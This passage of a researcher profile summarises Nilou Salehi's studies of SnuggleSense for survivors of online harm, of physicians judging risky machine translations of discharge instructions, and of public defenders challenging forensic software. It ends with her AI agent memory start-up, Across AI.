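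The researchers tested the site in July and August 2023 with 32 people recruited through a West Coast university. Twenty-two were women, and the average age was about 21. All had experienced online harm in the previous six months, most often name-calling or deliberate embarrassment. Each participant made two plans for the same incident in random order, one by simply writing it out and one with SnuggleSense, and had 15 minutes for each. An earlier pilot with 35 survivors had supplied more than 200 suggestions.

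| Average result | Writing unaided | SnuggleSense |
|---|---|---|
| Guidance (rating from 1 to 7) | 4.94 | 6.13 |
| Support (1 to 7) | 4.56 | 5.75 |
| Help with making sense of the harm (1 to 7) | 4.75 | 6.06 |
| Empowerment (1 to 7) | 4.91 | 5.94 |
| Agency (1 to 7) | 5.50 | 5.53 |
| Meeting the participant's own goals (1 to 7) | 4.35 | 5.56 |
| Different people or groups in the plan | 3.16 | 4.34 |
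| Actions in the plan | 4.50 | 6.25 |

Every difference except the one for agency was statistically significant. Some participants felt more in control when they could move notes around, while others preferred to think for themselves without seeing what strangers had done. The suggestions were the most popular feature, with 12 of the 32 participants ranking them most useful. One participant said the site "definitely made me feel like I wasn't alone".

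The share of participants who planned to ignore, block, delete or leave also fell, from 53% to 28%. The share who wanted advice from members of an online community rose from 6% to 41%, and the share who wanted offenders to explain themselves rose from 6% to 34%. Xiao and colleagues see this as a move towards community support and healing. But about 42% of the actions in the SnuggleSense plans came from the suggestions, so some of the added variety is other people's ideas. The share who asked for ordinary moderation also rose, from 72% to 88%.

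The experiment is fairly convincing evidence that these students preferred SnuggleSense to a blank page, but it cannot show whether the restorative questions made the difference, because participants got the questions, suggestions and timeline together. A fairer test would compare SnuggleSense with an equally well-designed form based on reporting and blocking. Xiao and colleagues also did not check whether participants carried out their plans. For 24 of the 32 participants, at least some of the offenders were strangers, who may be impossible to find and may have little reason to explain themselves.

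## Machine translation, AI in court and a start-up company (2022 to 2026)

From 2022, Salehi and her co-authors published research on a decision that American doctors face when a patient who can't read English leaves the emergency department. For example, a doctor may have written instructions in English for a patient who reads only Chinese. Google Translate can translate them in seconds, but the doctor can't read Chinese and has to decide whether to hand over the translation without knowing what it says.

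In 2019, Elaine Khoong of the University of California, San Francisco, and colleagues tested Google Translate on discharge instructions and found that about 2% of the Spanish sentences and 8% of the Chinese ones could have caused significant harm. One English sentence told patients to stop taking a kidney medicine until they had spoken to their kidney doctor, but the Chinese translation told them to keep taking it.

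### How clinicians were coping

For *Beyond General Purpose Machine Translation* (2022), Deng, Mehandru and colleagues interviewed 20 US clinicians, including surgeons, nurses and midwives. Most turned first to professional interpreters. Some used Google Translate only to check a word in a language they partly knew. Others used it when they could not get an interpreter. One family doctor described using it "out of sheer desperation" after 15 minutes on hold at six in the morning.

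The clinicians took more risks when less depended on the answer. They might use Google Translate to ask about a patient's medical history but would call an interpreter to obtain consent. A kidney specialist gave a practical reason: "Nobody would back me up for the Google Translate."

They also checked human interpreters by asking them to repeat in English what the patient had just heard, and by noticing when a long exchange produced a very short summary. They watched the patient's face, or asked the patient to explain the plan back. These checks depend on a conversation, so they are much less useful for a sheet of paper that the patient will read at home.

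### Quality estimation and back-translation

*Physician Detection of Clinical Harm in Machine Translation* (Mehandru, Agrawal and colleagues, 2023) tested two ways to help doctors judge machine translations. In quality estimation, a model predicts how good a translation is without a correct translation to compare it with. Back-translation converts the translated text back into its original language so that the user can look for errors. Nikita Mehandru of Berkeley led the study, and the co-authors included Khoong and two University of Maryland researchers, Marine Carpuat and Ge Gao. Carpuat led the National Science Foundation project that funded the study (award 2147292), with Gao and Salehi.

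The researchers took 28 sentences from six real discharge instructions, favouring those likely to be mistranslated, and translated them into Chinese with Google Translate. Three bilingual physicians judged whether each translation conveyed the English meaning and how dangerous it was. They failed 13 of the 28. Nine translations carried at least a moderate clinical risk, and one of those was life-threatening.

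The 65 physicians who took part knew no Chinese. They first saw each sentence with its translation and no help, said whether they would give it to a patient, and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. They then went through the same sentences again, 30 with a quality estimate and 35 with a back-translation by Google Translate. The researchers asked everyone to ignore legal worries and to assume that an interpreter had already gone over the instructions with the patient.

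The quality estimates came from COMET-QE, a 2021 model that scores each translation between −1 and 1. Few doctors would know how to interpret such a score, so the researchers turned it into three labels. A score above 0.101 meant that the translation was consistent with the English, a score between 0.072 and 0.101 meant that it kept most of the meaning, and a lower score meant that it had lost significant parts. The researchers chose the cut-offs using 125 sentences from simulated medical conversations, which one bilingual physician had checked.

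The main measure was confidence-weighted accuracy. A physician with confidence c gained c/5 for a correct decision and lost c/5 for a wrong one, and the score was the average over all sentences. A wrong answer given with full confidence therefore lowered the score five times as much as one given with the lowest confidence. The published averages appear to be percentages, so a perfect score would be 100.

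Physicians who saw quality estimates scored 19.6 on average, up from 11.2 without help (p = 0.03). Those who saw back-translations scored 8.6, compared with 7.9 without help, a difference that could easily be chance. For a physician who always chose the middle confidence rating, going from 11.2 to 19.6 would be a modest gain, from being right about 59% of the time to about 66%. The quality-estimation group was also 3.3 points ahead before anyone received help, so the gap between the two final scores somewhat overstates the difference between the methods.

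For the dangerous translations, the result went the other way:

| What the English sentence told the patient | Clinical risk of the translation | Correct decisions with back-translation | Correct decisions with quality estimation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resume two epilepsy drugs and take a third for a week | Life-threatening | 97% | 80% |
| Start two antibiotics for seven days | High | 94% | 53% |
| Surgeons drained your knee | High | 91% | 37% |
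| Drink fluids today | Moderate | 89% | 40% |
| Do not drink or drive on this painkiller | Moderate | 71% | 43% |

Much of this is due to the labels. Of the nine translations with at least a moderate risk, COMET-QE put only two in the lowest category, while it rated five as keeping most of the meaning and two as consistent with the English. A doctor who reads that a translation keeps most of the meaning still does not know whether the missing part is medically important, such as a dose. The labels were more useful across the whole set. A physician who handed over only the translations marked as consistent would have made the right decision for 19 of the 28.

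A back-translation can show a doctor who doesn't know Chinese what has gone wrong. When a human translated the Chinese epilepsy instruction into English, the diagnosis was "seizure of seizure" and one of the drugs had become "Clonazepam-am-bridge". But the second translation can introduce its own mistakes, so an odd back-translation may come from a good Chinese sentence. It can also repair mistakes in the first translation.

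This probably made the physicians more cautious in general. The back-translation group did worse than the quality-estimation group on translations that were fine, and a doctor who refused every translation would catch every dangerous one. But withholding a good translation sends the patient home with nothing to read. Mehandru and colleagues suggest combining the two methods, which seems sensible, but they did not test this. They also left patients' own understanding for later work.

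### How well people judge translations now

The error rates in these studies come from earlier versions of Google Translate, and translation software has changed a great deal since. It is still hard to judge a text one cannot read, however, and better software may make people less watchful.

Carpuat, Gao and Yimin Xiao, who had all worked on the hospital experiment, returned to this question without Salehi. Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Machine Translation Literacy*, asked 452 visitors to a language museum in Washington, D.C., to help a fictional Spanish speaker find a lost item. Visitors read four Spanish messages with English translations and chose which of two pictures matched each message. The researchers planted errors in the second and third translations. One error turned a message about stepping on letters in many languages into "Write letters and signs of many languages",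 which suggested a wall of sticky notes instead of a decorated floor.

Visitors with good Spanish noticed every type of error. Those with some Spanish noticed clumsy English but missed changes of meaning. Those with no Spanish did not rate any of the faulty translations significantly lower, even when the English was odd. Many people who relied on a bad translation did not particularly believe it, but they had no way to check it and no other information to rely on.

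Only 63 visitors knew no Spanish, and the researchers split them among three types of error, so the study could have missed a small ability to spot mistakes. A museum game is also very different from an emergency department. Still, the study gives little reason to think that ordinary users have become good at spotting mistakes on their own.

Automatic quality scores can also be misleading. In *How Far Can Machine Translation Quality Take You?*, Mohammed, Naszadi and Niculae (2026) had four language models translate 360 short English texts, each about one person, into Arabic, Russian and Romanian. Native speakers then counted the people in each translation. EuroLLM 22B had the highest or nearly the highest estimated quality in all three languages, but readers of its translations counted correctly only 77% to 81% of the time. Gemma 3 12B had slightly lower estimated quality, but readers of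 its translations counted correctly 87% to 89% of the time. In a typical failure, the translation switched from "her" to "his" halfway through, so that one architect seemed to be two people.

These were fairly small models, so their failure rates are weak evidence about the best systems of 2026. The scores have a weakness similar to the one in the hospital experiment, where a translation could read well and keep most of its meaning but lose the part that mattered. Neither later study repeats that experiment with physicians and current software.

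### Challenging forensic software in court

Salehi studied contestability in court with Angela Jin, the doctoral student whose work on school preference forms she was also mentoring. Contestability is the practical ability of affected people to question and challenge a system's output. A defendant cannot decline a facial recognition match the way a doctor can decline to use a translation they distrust, and has to persuade a court to doubt it.

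For *(Beyond) Reasonable Doubt*, Jin and Salehi (2024) interviewed 17 people in US public defence, which represents defendants who cannot afford a lawyer. Thirteen were public defenders, and the rest were technical or legal specialists who helped them. The interviews took place between December 2022 and August 2023 and covered software that the government uses to investigate and convict people, such as facial recognition, gunshot detection and programs that analyse mixed DNA samples.

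Defenders often had trouble finding out what the software had done, or even that anyone had used it. Several believed that police hid their use of facial recognition. One explained how a search could go unmentioned in court. The software produces a ranked list of faces, and an officer picks one as a lead. A detective then shows a witness that person's photograph alongside five others. If the witness picks it, the prosecution presents that identification in court. The defence cannot demand a hearing on whether the software is reliable, because such hearings apply only to evidence for the trial, and the software's output is officially only a lead.

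When defenders did know about the software, companies might refuse to explain it, calling it a trade secret. A technology law expert described non-disclosure agreements so strict that, read literally, they barred an expert who found a fault from telling the court without the company's permission. Some information did not exist. One defender said police had to keep a screenshot of only the first eight of about 200 facial recognition results.

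Defenders also found that when they came close to a serious challenge, the prosecution or the company would withdraw the software evidence, or the prosecution would offer a better plea deal. A lawyer has to put the client first and will usually accept, so the next defendant faces the same software, still untested in court.

Defenders who did get to argue the point then had to contend with judges and jurors who trusted machines. Some judges treated DNA software as if it were ordinary DNA testing, which is much better established for a large, clean sample from one person. For a mixed sample, the software calculates a likelihood ratio:

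likelihood ratio = P(DNA evidence if the defendant contributed) / P(DNA evidence if the defendant did not)

This ratio is easy to mistake for the chance that the defendant contributed. If the other evidence puts the odds of that at 1 to 10,000 and the software reports a ratio of 1,000, multiplying the two gives odds of 1 to 10, or a probability of about 9%. Real ratios can be far larger, and the law expert said that a figure like 800 octillion sounds like certainty to a jury. The ratio also depends on the hypotheses the laboratory enters. Some defenders complained that laboratories ran only the prosecution's version, and that asking for another run could reveal the defence's strategy to the prosecutor.

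Expert witnesses could explain all this if the defence could find and pay them. Many people with the right knowledge work for the software companies or the government, and the few independent ones are overworked. In one defender's area, the court paid experts only at the end of the case. A defender said in-house experts make a "night and day" difference, but most offices cannot afford them.

Jin and Salehi did not interview judges, prosecutors, police or the laboratories, so their study cannot show how often any of this happens or what the other side would say. It is strongest on how a challenge works in practice. Publishing a program's error rate, a common proposal for making such software accountable, does little for a defendant whose lawyer does not know that the police used the program or cannot get a hearing about it. Jin and Salehi recommend involving defenders in designing performance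 tests and building tools that help them share expertise. Salehi has also worked on a National Science Foundation project, led by Aditya Parameswaran of Berkeley, to help defence lawyers analyse police and court data.

### Awards and appointments

The hospital experiment appeared in 2023 at EMNLP, a major conference on language technology. According to an unsigned, undated YesPress profile, *Nilou Salehi*, her translation work won an Outstanding Paper Award there. Salehi lists EMNLP among the conferences that have honoured her research, but the award's name and year come only from the profile. The profile also mentions a collaboration on translation with the AI researcher Timnit Gebru, who is not an author of either of the translation papers that Salehi and Mehandru wrote with Deng and with Carpuat's group.

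Salehi has become an associate professor at Berkeley and joined the chip company NVIDIA's advisory board on generative AI. YesPress dates the NVIDIA appointment to 2023. The date of her promotion is less clear. SiliconANGLE's *AI agents are practical. Reliability is another matter* (2024) still called her an assistant professor that November, though the reporter may have used her old title.

### Across AI

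In 2024 Salehi co-founded Across AI, a San Francisco company that set out to build AI software for corporate sales teams. Steven Mih, who had founded Ahana, a data company that IBM bought, became chief executive. Afshin Nikzad, who had studied school preferences with Salehi, became chief technology officer while on leave from the University of Southern California. Salehi was chief product officer. According to CRN's *Startup Across AI Looks To Improve Agentic AI Tech For Business Workflows*, the company had raised $5.7 million in seed funding in a round co-led by the investment firms Village Global and Cota Capital.

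Across AI planned to build a memory for AI agents, programs that use a language model to carry out a task in several steps. Businesses often give agents access to their records through retrieval-augmented generation, in which software searches for relevant documents and adds them to the model's instructions. In its launch statement, *Seed Round Funding Co-Led by Village Global and Cota Capital* (2024), Across AI objected that this method treats all data equally. For example, if a customer's budget was frozen in January and approved in June, a search might find the January note and lead the agent to write off the sale. Across AI said its memory would keep current information, discard old information, and use what it had learned to recommend actions or draft documents.

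The problem is real, but at the launch the company offered no evidence of having solved it. In its statement, the company promised "accurate, verifiable insights" but reported no test or comparison with rival products. Mih told CRN that large companies were helping to develop the software but declined to name them, and the first product was not due until the second quarter of 2025. Across AI also says its technology grew out of Berkeley research and National Science Foundation grants. Salehi's studies of translation are relevant to designing software that people can sensibly trust, but they did not test an agent's memory or its usefulness to a salesperson.

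In the SiliconANGLE interview, a week before the launch, she argued for giving AI agents a lasting, shared memory, which she said would be "a big unlock". A conventional database has a fixed structure and returns predictable results, she said, whereas agents behave differently from one occasion to the next. Without such a memory, an agent that gets around a problem today would have to work it out again tomorrow. She traced her interest in the subject to the medical translation errors.

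The translation errors are a slightly awkward example, because a system can make the same dangerous mistake every time. Memory that helps an agent repeat what worked could also lead it to repeat a mistake nobody had noticed, and Salehi's own experiments suggest that such mistakes are hard to notice.

She was more cautious about what agents could take over. She said scheduling meetings is harder than it looks because people keep many of their rules about time in their heads, where software cannot find them. She thought agents were more promising for well-understood processes that needed better coordination. In late 2024 she expected agents that worked across companies to become practical within five years, and thought engineers would spend five to ten years getting them to work together reliably.

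The latest dated account of her position, from August 18, 2025, is the description of In Her Ellement's podcast episode *Building with Purpose with Across AI's Nilou Salehi* (2025). It calls her co-CEO and says she had paused her Berkeley professorship to start the company. YesPress also says she is on leave, but calls her chief product officer. Neither source shows whether she was still running Across AI or had returned to Berkeley by late 2026.
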